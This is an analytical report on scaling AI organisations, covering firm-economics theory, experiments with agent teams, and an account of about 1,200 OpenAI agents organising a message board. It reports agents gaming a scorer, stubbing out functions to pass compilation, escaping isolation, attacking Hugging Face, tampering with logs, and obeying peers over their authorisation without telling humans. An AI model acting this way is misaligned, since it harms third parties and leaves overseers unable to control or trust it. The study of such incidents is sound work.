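Copies of one model don't compete for promotion or need time off, so they lack many of the reasons employees have to neglect their work. But shared training does not ensure that copies pursue the same aim. If a company tells one copy to cut costs and another to deliver every order on time, the two may work against each other as two human departments would. Dai also assumed that the copies would want what one person wanted, but misaligned copies might not. If they all shared an aim that the owner would reject, none would have a motive to report the others.

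Calvo and Wellisz's result also weakens the argument that shared aims would let an organisation grow without limit. In their model, shirking makes a large firm more expensive to run but doesn't limit its size. If the same is true of real firms, loyal workers would make an AI organisation cheaper to run, but something else would determine how large it could grow. But Dai's list of costs goes beyond shirking to include problems closely related to collusion, such as employees hiding what they know to gain an advantage.

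To understand control loss, it helps to divide communication into the four steps van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn use. The sender formulates and transmits a message, and the recipient interprets and remembers it. Computers transmit and store text without error, so an AI organisation avoids most of the distortion that turned Bartlett's owl into a cat. It can also give every agent the head's original instructions, so agents at the bottom don't depend on a version passed down through five managers. Losses would then no longer accumulate from level to level, as Williamson assumed, and his model suggests that this could allow a far larger organisation.

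Instructions remain hard to write and interpret. "Make the shop profitable by spring" leaves the same gaps whether a person or an agent reads it. Copies of an agent may fill those gaps in the same way, which makes their work more consistent but may also lead them all to make the same mistake. The study of 215 departments suggests that agents in different situations also need different guidance on how to work. If results remain easier to control than methods, an owner could get the result they requested by means they would have rejected.

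Reports going up are harder to handle than orders going down because there is much more to read. If 1.6 million copies each write 50 tokens a second, they produce about 7 trillion tokens a day. Suppose the agent at the top can hold 262,000 tokens at once, the context size that Epoch AI assumes in its index of computing capacity. A day's text would then be about 26 million times too long for it to read at once. If summarising agents each condense what they read tenfold, the organisation needs eight layers of them, more than the six levels of the 100,000-worker hierarchy above. Most of the text would be reasoning and code that no leader needs, but even if only one token in a thousand matters, the organisation still needs five layers.

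Every summary leaves something out, and the agent that writes it can't know everything its superior will later want to ask. A human minister who doubts a report may wait weeks for an answer. An AI organisation has an advantage because it can keep the full records and send an AI copy to search them whenever a question comes up, but this only helps if somebody thinks to ask.

Patel's merging would avoid some of the summaries, but it would take a lot of computation. If a central model trained on everything its copies wrote, and was the same size as them, it would need about three times the computation they had used, because training takes more computation than generating text. Patel proposed more efficient methods, but an executive that absorbs the full experience of a million copies remains a proposal. He also noted that it might be better for models to keep communicating in discrete tokens,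 which need not stand for words, because this forces the sender to compress information into a useful insight.

Communication channels multiply in groups of agents as they do in groups of people, though agents can handle far more of them. Suppose every member of a group sends every other member a 100-token message each hour. A person reading nonstop at 240 words a minute could keep up with about 190 colleagues. In a group of a thousand, each agent would receive nearly 100,000 tokens an hour and fill a 262,000-token memory in about two and a half hours. In a group of ten thousand, the memory would fill in 16 minutes. Larger groups would need to filter messages or route them through intermediaries, as human organisations do. How well agents manage this in practice has to be tested by experiment.

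Hayek's local facts are the hardest problem to solve by copying a model. Two copies start with the same training, but after a morning on different tasks each has information that the other lacks. A company can put a copy wherever it has a computer and a record of what is happening there. In a software firm, nearly everything relevant is already in files, but on a hospital ward much of it is in the nurses' heads or visible only to someone in the room. An agent can't use that information until a person or a sensor records it. Agents do weaken one part of Hayek's argument, because they can read millions of individual reports instead of relying on statistics that lump unlike cases together.

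People outside the organisation would still have reasons to conceal what they know. In his exchange with Shah, Dai gave the example of a monopolist who wants to charge each buyer just under the most that buyer would pay. If asked, buyers would understate that amount. An AI company with perfectly honest workers could still face the same problem with its customers, its suppliers and anyone trying to stop it.

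A single organisation that ran everything would also lose the prices that rival firms generate. Hayek argued that even one mind that had all the facts would need something like prices to weigh different uses of resources. Dai's AGI could calculate internal prices, but it would have no competitors to show when it had them wrong. Patel likewise thought an AI firm would need the profits and losses of a real market to correct its plans. Dai recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets, and he called this a warning about his own kind of prediction.

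AI may not favour large firms over small ones. Coase observed that most inventions change both the cost of using markets and the cost of organising work inside a firm. The telephone would make firms smaller if it helped buyers and sellers more than managers. Agents that can compare a thousand suppliers and negotiate with each would also make markets cheaper to use, and the result might be a network of many small firms with different owners.

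An AI organisation of any size would have an owner outside it. Patel expected this to make the principal-agent problem worse, because the AI executives would know almost everything about the company while its shareholders knew as little as they do now. Williamson's model treats the owner and the head as one person. An AI that runs the company for an outside owner adds a step at the top, and the work of everyone below is multiplied by the share of the owner's intention kept at that step. If the AI at the top carries out only half of what the owner intended, the whole organisation can achieve at most half, even if a million copies communicate perfectly.

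## Do teams of AI agents achieve more as they grow?

A team of agents usually gets more done than a single agent when the work splits into independent parts. When each step depends on the one before, adding agents has often made the result worse. Most controlled comparisons so far involve fewer than a hundred agents, so they provide little direct evidence about an AI organisation the size of a ministry.

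### Work that splits and work that doesn't

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without checking them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks to the others and checks their results. In a decentralised team, all the agents talk to each other and try to agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents talk among themselves.

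The researchers, most of them at Google, tested all five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), for a total of 180 configurations. The benchmarks covered financial analysis, web research, office work and planning in the video game Minecraft. A team got the same instructions, tools and total computing budget as a single agent, so each team member could use less computing than an agent working alone.

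| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Minecraft planning | Turns per task | Error spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35% success | 57% success | 7 | 1.0 |
| Independent team | 57% better | 70% worse | 11 | 17.2 |
| Centralised team | 81% better | 50% worse | 28 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised team | 75% better | 42% worse | 26 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid team | 73% better | 39% worse | 44 | 5.1 |

The team results for finance and Minecraft are changes relative to the single agent's success rate. A turn is one round of reasoning and response. The last two columns are averages over all the tasks, including two benchmarks the researchers added later.

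The agents' logs show why the results for finance and Minecraft differed so much. A single agent studying a merger searched the news, then opened the company's filings, and ran out of budget before it had looked widely enough. A centralised team gave the news to one agent, the filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, and success rose from 35% to 63%. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three quick steps: look up the recipe, place the materials, and craft. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

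The other tasks fell between these extremes. Teams did between 9% better and 35% worse than one agent at web research, and between 6% better and 11% worse at office work. The two later benchmarks, which brought the total to 260 configurations, tested fixing bugs in real software and command-line tasks. Every kind of team did slightly worse than one agent at fixing bugs, and between 2% better and 19% worse at command-line tasks. Averaged over all the results, teams and single agents performed almost equally well.

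The error figure of 17.2 is easy to misread. The paper defines it as an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which the researchers derived from the text the agents generated. But in a summary for Google's website, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) described it as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Independent teams failed 63% of their tasks and single agents failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Error spread also did not predict performance once Kim and colleagues had accounted for their other measures. But having an orchestrator check the work seemed to help. Agents working alone left out a fact they needed in 16–25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams.

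Agents communicated much more as teams grew. The total number of turns rose roughly with the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team about tripled the turns. On a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four had little left for their own reasoning. The researchers tested two models in teams of up to nine agents. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best in teams of seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

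Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, presumably because there was less left to gain. This threshold predicted 94% of the results on the two later benchmarks. But six benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers treat the finding that teamwork hurts when a single agent is already strong as a pattern rather than a confirmed effect. If the pattern holds, teams will stop being useful for today's tasks as models improve, though people may then give them harder ones.

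The fixed budget was necessary for a fair comparison, but it limits what we can conclude about very large teams. A company normally adds agents to apply more computation to a problem. An agent that shares a budget with eight others and has only a few hundred tokens is in a very different position from one that can write millions.

A bigger budget still can't speed up steps that have to happen in order. Computer engineers describe this limit with Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N agents divide the rest perfectly, then

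speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

With s at 5%, 10 agents finish about 7 times as fast as one, while 1,000 agents and a million agents both finish about 20 times as fast. The formula assumes that communication takes no time, so real teams will do worse.

Searching software for security flaws can be done mostly in parallel, because one agent can search a file without waiting for another to finish. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of coordination on this task. The company's Frontier Red Team, which studies risks from Anthropic's models, gave 45 agents the same instructions, a computer each and a shared forum, and set them to work on 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid.

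Running the Mythos Preview model, the 45 coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 flaws per million tokens. Independent agents, each searching its own section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million. But roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had been told to look. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in flaws per token.

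Much of the advantage may therefore have come from freedom to choose where to search, which a single agent could also have had. Coordination still changed what the agents did, since they built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so a company might want to use both. The coordinated agents also kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate. However, the experiment used only one team size, so it cannot show whether 90 agents would have found twice as many. The choice of model clearly mattered, because 45 agents running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

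### Shared code and scattered facts

An agent that misses a security flaw doesn't hurt the other agents' searches, but in a large program, one agent's change can break another's. The red team tested this by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents proposed changes to a shared version of the code, and a change counted only after the group merged it.

Groups of agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a much smaller share of their changes as they grew. Eighty agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes and left most unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by staying out of each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

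All the models built poor games, which ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling interfaces. The share of merged changes therefore measures how well the agents avoided getting in each other's way, not the quality of what they built. The instructions also made little difference, whether they let the agents form their own teams, prescribed the teams or made one agent chief executive.

At Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, roles made a large difference. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor started with agents of equal rank that claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and some failed to unlock it afterward. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. When Cursor removed the locks, the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes.

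Cursor then split the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which each finished one task and ignored the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. This let hundreds of agents work on the same code. Cursor also tried adding an agent to combine the workers' output and check its quality, but it delayed the others, and the workers could handle conflicts well enough themselves.

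An agent's job title may have little effect when nothing enforces it. In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff set up a technology company staffed by AI agents and told one of them, Kyle, to act as chief executive. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* explains that the software gave Kyle no control over the other agents, and they had no instructions to follow him. Once, after Ratliff asked about their weekend, the agents discussed a company hike until they had used up $30 of prepaid computing credit. But enforcement can't be the whole explanation for Cursor's success. Lin thought the wording of the instructions mattered more than the software around the agents.

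Teams of agents can also develop too much administration that nobody designed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes a test in which 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to develop a colony. Zombies attacked on the first night, and the agents dropped many of their ambitious plans. Later, four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to put one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

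Another problem is that copies of one model tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and each wrote a program that repeatedly requested a place, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. People might also try to jump a queue, but they are less likely to all choose the same method.

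Facts can be harder for agents to share than code. In a third experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that no other agent knew, and together these showed which option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every case, so the models could reason well enough to solve the problem. The groups failed because the information was divided among their agents. Some agents never mentioned what only they knew, and others went along with the majority once it had formed.

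James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, found a similar problem with expertise. He told Science News that even when all the agents know which of them is the expert, they look for a compromise instead of deferring to that agent. He thinks they are trying too hard to be agreeable.

For a small problem, the obvious remedy is to give everything to one agent, but a ministry's files would fill any model's context many times over. Its agents would have to recognise when a fact matters to someone else and press the point until the others listen, which most of these groups of four failed to do. The results for Mythos 5 suggest that this ability can improve quickly from one model to the next, but its groups still failed about one time in seven, even with only four members.

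### How people made large projects work

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described having 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. He reported that the project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000 at list prices. The agents had no manager. Each claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder, and any other agent that tried to claim the same task had to choose a different one.

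Carlini spent most of his effort on tests. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one and fix it. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which was effectively a single test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so having 16 agents helped no more than having one.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files. He left a random selection to the agents' compiler, so that different agents ran into different bugs. Adding agents then helped again, but only after a person had worked out how to divide a task that had seemed impossible to split.

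The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build Linux for three processor families. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections. But it still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than the code GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off. In a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, compared the result to a competent textbook compiler that a team of strong undergraduates might write.

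Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several weaknesses but did not fully succeed. He thought the project had almost reached the limit of what its model, Opus 4.6, could do. The earlier Opus 4.5 could not produce a compiler that worked on large real programs. More agents might have finished the achievable work sooner, but nothing in Carlini's account suggests that they would have raised Opus 4.6's limit.

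In a larger project that began in May, agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from another programming language into Rust (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Up to 64 agents worked at once, and translating the 535,496 lines of code took 11 days and about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model the agents used, so his comparison with human labour is not neutral.

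For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught errors in code that looked plausible and compiled but would have crashed the program. The translation first produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the system sorted by section and divided among the 64 agents.

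Getting the agents to work side by side took some trial and error. About two minutes into the main translation, they began running commands that hid or erased each other's unfinished changes. When Sumner later asked for all the sections to compile, some agents removed compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed these problems and changed the instructions. He monitored the work for most of the 11 days, so even a team with two reviewers for every writer needed a person to supervise it.

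The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. People later found 19 things that the translation had broken, and the team has fixed them. The test results are strong evidence that the agents did real work, but the project was unusually well suited to them. The old program already showed exactly what the new one should do, and the tests could detect most mistakes without a person reading the code.

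This helps explain why agents could write a useful compiler but not an enjoyable game. A test can check whether a compiler translates a line correctly, but a test of whether a game is fun is much harder to write. Anthropic concluded that its models had poor taste and needed a lot of human direction.

### Training agents to work together

Most of these teams depended on human-written instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's research tool, whose instructions fixed each agent's role and how many agents to use. The tool scored 90% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own test but used 3.75 times as many tokens, and Epoch thought the extra tokens explained much of such systems' advantage.

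Epoch expected hand-written roles to disappear as developers trained models for teamwork directly. It compared these roles to the phrase "let's think step by step", which users once added to requests to get better reasoning. Developers then trained models to reason before answering, which made the phrase unnecessary. A trained team could also decide how to divide an unfamiliar job, which a fixed set of roles might not fit.

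Models would probably learn teamwork through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. A model trained only on solo tasks has never been rewarded for telling another agent something useful. If a whole team shares one score, the team can raise it by sharing a decisive fact and lower it by using up its budget on small talk. The model might then learn habits that are hard to write down as instructions, such as when to interrupt a colleague.

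OpenAI has started to train some models this way. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews that the models sometimes train alongside other agents, with tools to message them and encouragement to reach objectives together. This probably contributed to the behaviour of the agents that organised themselves in July 2026. Brown called teamwork very difficult to train. One difficulty is that a joint score doesn't show which of a hundred agents contributed to it, and another is that each practice run requires running the whole team.

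Anthropic concluded from its experiments that making individual agents more intelligent does not naturally produce coordination. If so, training agents to coordinate could bring gains that a stronger model alone would not. But OpenAI's recent models are also better at working alone, so we can't tell from their successes in teams how much this training contributed. To find out, researchers would need to compare two versions of a model that differed only in whether they had practised in teams.

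Training agents to work in teams could make other problems worse. Understanding AI suggests that it could lead to groupthink, and that agents that learned to trust their teammates might also trust strangers on the internet. The groups of four that gave in to a mistaken majority needed members who were more willing to disagree, and a developer could accidentally train away that willingness by rewarding smooth cooperation.

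### Teams of thousands

Several groups have used far more than a hundred agents at once, usually on work that can be divided into separate tasks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes an October 2026 study of data from millions of mouse brain cells. Each agent investigated the effect of disrupting one gene, and the system combined their reports. It finished in 32 minutes, while the researchers estimated that people would need months to a year to review the same material.

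On the largest workload, a single agent cited 11 scientific references, while the thousands of agents together cited more than 700. Experts who did not know which system wrote which report preferred the team's 75% of the time. This is good evidence that a large team can cover more material than one agent, but the agents hardly had to depend on each other, and the team presumably used much more computation. Scientists still have to test the findings, which include a possible link between cholesterol and a rare brain disease.

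Zou's group used a similar division of labour in the Virtual Biotech, a simulated drug company. A chief scientist agent directs ten types of specialist agent, and a critic looks for mistakes. The system can run thousands of copies of the specialists. The agents turned messy records of 55,984 clinical trials into an organised dataset. Here too, one agent could clean up the record of a trial without knowing much about the others.

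Mathematics may be a harder test because the steps of a proof depend on each other, though mathematicians can try several routes at once and divide a proof into smaller results. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents working together had solved a famous problem in a few days. The problem was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The announcement doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered, since a smaller team might have found the same proof more slowly.

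In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) accepts that large teams save time but doubts that they can solve much harder problems. He compares experiments on parallel agents with models that predict explosive growth in AI abilities, and finds that the measured gains are far smaller than those assumed in the models. He concludes that even billions of copies of today's systems might not make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

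A simple formula shows how extra attempts can help enormously with one problem and hardly at all with another. If each agent has an independent chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of N agents solves it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each agent has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 agents, and success is almost certain with 1,000. If each agent's chance is one in a million, 10,000 agents have only a 1% chance. Copies that all try the same approach do worse, because their attempts aren't independent. Agents that build on each other's partial results could do better, and Naam's conclusion depends on how often they manage it. He says there is less experimental data than he would like and that new evidence could change his view.

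*SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) summarises a simulation by Pal, Wang and Buehler that compared agents developing technologies in a shared world with agents working alone. Interaction helped more when the agents had to build and maintain a collection of technologies than when they had to find one record-breaking object. The agents also took on roles that nobody had assigned and formed clusters with a few well-connected members. If larger groups did the same, they could avoid much of the overhead of every agent communicating with every other.

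These teams are all much smaller than a large bureaucracy. Even OpenAI's mathematics project, with 10,000 agents, would need 150 times as many to match the headcount of England's National Health Service. Google's experiments stopped at nine agents and Anthropic's at 80, so extending their curves to a million agents is guesswork. Anthropic has about 30,000 internal agents, but we can't tell from the count alone whether they work as one team.

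The price of the agents is unlikely to stop a government from trying. The compiler and Bun projects cost roughly $90 and $230 per agent per day at list prices. At those rates, 100,000 agents working around the clock for a year would cost between $3 billion and $9 billion, which a large state could afford.

It is less clear that the agents could do the work. A ministry that changes a tax rule also has to change its forms, its software and its staff's advice, and all of these have to agree. It has no set of a million tests to catch mistakes, and some taxpayers will look for ways around the new rule. Cursor's longest coding project took a little over three weeks, while a tax office has to keep its decisions consistent for decades as the law and its staff change.

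## What happened when about 1,200 agents organised themselves?

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to work separately on computer-security tasks. About 1,200 found a way to write to each other. In five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files and took on roles that nobody at OpenAI had given them. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People had set up most of the teams in earlier experiments and wanted them to cooperate, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep these agents apart.

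The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote before acting. When they report what an agent believed or wanted, they are interpreting that text.

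### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a program and one specified flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs unintentionally can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents rarely gave up on such tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About 22% of the tasks (198) had never been solved by any of the company's models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

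The agent that founded the main message board had one of the impossible tasks. It concluded that the specified flaw could never reveal the flag, and had noticed that other agents were running in parallel. Late on July 8 it posted a request for ideas where those agents could read it. Others found the message and worked out how to reply. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning.

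Agents had used other message boards before this one. OpenAI dates the first message to May 12, during a training run, and says its staff accidentally cleared a later board in early July while repairing the system that held it. Agents launched after the repair were exchanging messages again in less than a day, so the deletion evidently did little to stop the practice. One group started about five hours before the founder of this board, which had no information about it.

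Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They thought this would not be enough, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Agents on the board called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by the shortcut, because its transcript would show this. So the agents started looking for a general way to fool the scorer.

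Over the following days, they got around the controls meant to isolate them, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tampered with some records of their own actions. They hoped Hugging Face held clues about the scorer. At first only about 20% of the agents on the board took part in the attack. On the morning of July 11, one agent showed that it could get data out of the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% took part.

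Some of the 700 attackers may have helped only briefly before moving on. They are also a smaller share of all 1,200 agents, presumably because many of the others were not running at the time. But Wijk and colleagues estimate that by that afternoon about 60% of everything on the board related to the attack.

At around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the last of the 11 that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know why. Activity had already fallen substantially when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

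### How the board divided its work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder handed over its research in a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent noted one line of inquiry it could skip because the founder had already covered it. By the first morning, written files gave the board the kind of continuity that Weber saw in an office.

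The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began to distribute the work. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. When Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

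The share of assignments sent by the successor fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, though these estimates are rough. During the attack, other agents took the lead, including the one that had first gained deeper access to Hugging Face. The successor sent a few orders to look for a link between the company's systems and the programs in the tasks, but it seemed to lose interest when the agents it had assigned found none. Unlike people in a ministry, who obey whoever holds the office, the agents on the board followed one that had just found something useful and had enough budget left to organise the rest.

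Only about 5% of the roughly 70,000 messages the agents sent were mainly about coordination, such as claiming a task, proposing a plan or asking others to wait. Just over half shared information or ideas, and about a quarter asked questions or made requests. The investigators sorted messages by fixed patterns in their wording, so they probably put some task assignments in other categories.

On average, each agent posted about 60 messages in five days. The agents did not need a separate channel for each pair because they could all read the same board. But by the evening of July 9, the list of entries alone took up 14 megabytes, probably millions of tokens, which is far more than an agent could read at once.

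One agent responded by creating a personal mailbox, but nobody ever posted in it. Five hours later another agent had the same problem, apparently reinvented the mailbox and asked others to reply there. By then agents were already used to posting at the top level of the board, where a colleague without a mailbox still got its reply. The idea spread slowly until a later agent saw another agent's mailbox, copied it and received 124 entries in its own. By the end of July 13, more than 19,000 messages had gone through mailboxes.

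The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a project or a file, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, a shared file disappeared and the agent that owned it stopped answering. A teammate had a copy, but restoring it would break the rule that only the owner could make changes. The teammate looked for a precedent and found that another agent had once waited and then acted in an emergency. The teammate then announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate.

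Other agents treated the same rules as a formality. One announced a riskier plan, gave everyone about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody did. In another case, an agent found that somebody had changed its files despite its request to hold off, so a job was about to run with the wrong contents. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a shared queue with its jobs and had ignored requests to pause. The board provided no way to punish such an agent or remove it from a project, so a hold worked only when others chose to respect it.

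It was also hard to know who was giving an order, because anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and that the post had set off an action. Some agents then began to add cryptographic signatures, which let readers check that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one reader acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

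Some of the research needed volunteers, because to learn how the scorer worked or whether a target program could be swapped for an easier one, an agent had to run an experiment that could ruin its own task. The successor appointed long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. In one case, an agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the first agent was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could "save hundreds". The first agent seems to have agreed, but the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

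In another case, the agent that authorised an experiment told the volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". An earlier volunteer had announced a risky test and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the others grew concerned and warned everyone not to repeat it. The board was more careful with this kind of test after that.

Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed. One agent, asked to give up a very large remaining budget, reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", so a sacrifice was rational. That makes the choice look less generous, but expecting to fail doesn't explain all of the agents' cooperation. Agents often shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own task, and some set up experiments whose results could arrive only after their own run had ended. The investigators saw a few explicit trades of favours but noticed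 no agents living off the work of others.

This bears on the claim by Wei Dai and others that copies in future AI companies would have few of the conflicting interests that divide employees. The agents had different tasks and, formally, no common employer on the board, yet they did a good deal of unpaid work on a shared project. About 95% ran the same unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. This similarity may also explain why they often understood messages so short that an outsider could hardly make sense of them.

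### Why agents joined an attack they knew was out of scope

To find out why the attack grew so fast, the investigators had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
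| To get shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined without being ordered to. They had the same problem as everyone else on the board and saw others working on what looked like the best available lead. Many could not explain exactly how the attack would help them, and hoped only to find something interesting and share it.

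In a smaller check of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate way to complete the work. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

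An instruction from another agent could also override such doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no more right than the first to approve the attack. One OpenAI researcher told investigators that the models had in some cases been trained to collaborate with other agents, which might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions.

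A few agents read what was happening, called it unethical and left. Another proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, using an account it had no right to use, and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access, and the first agent obeyed. The second agent had itself found the credentials that helped start the attack on Hugging Face, so it objected to deceiving one of the company's users but not to breaking into its servers.

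A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what the others were doing, and none did. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to reach anyone. Others took their concerns to the board and treated it as the proper authority. An office employee with doubts can go to a manager, a regulator or a newspaper, but these agents mostly consulted colleagues who were already taking part.

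OpenAI believes the agents' habit of seeking each other out began with the teamwork training it gives some of its models. In rare cases, agents that had no messaging tools during training also found ways to communicate. Severe forms of this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company lists three other causes: the model had learned to cheat for higher scores, it persisted with impossible tasks, and it adopted goals from other agents.

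*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues for a more worrying version of this explanation, in which highly persistent models were trained while a message board was already active, creating a feedback loop of misaligned behaviour. If agents with access to a board got better scores, training would have rewarded them for using it. OpenAI's figures fit this account, but they don't show how much of the increase came from the boards and how much from ordinary training in teamwork. Separating the two would require training a similar model with no board to find.

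### What the group could do that one agent could not

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest examples are the experiments with volunteers. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never observe what the scorer did next. On the board, one agent could risk its own run and others could use the result. After several failed attempts by others, about half a dozen agents helped one volunteer prepare such an experiment, which returned a small piece of information about the scorer. Later volunteers used that information to improve their own experiments.

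Ideas also improved as they passed from one agent to another. At least three agents seem to have made the same discovery before the agent whose version became popular, though the investigators had to reconstruct the times and could have them wrong. The later agent posted working code, and within hours several others had reproduced and extended it. The investigators are not sure why the earlier versions went unnoticed. One possible reason is that they lacked instructions.

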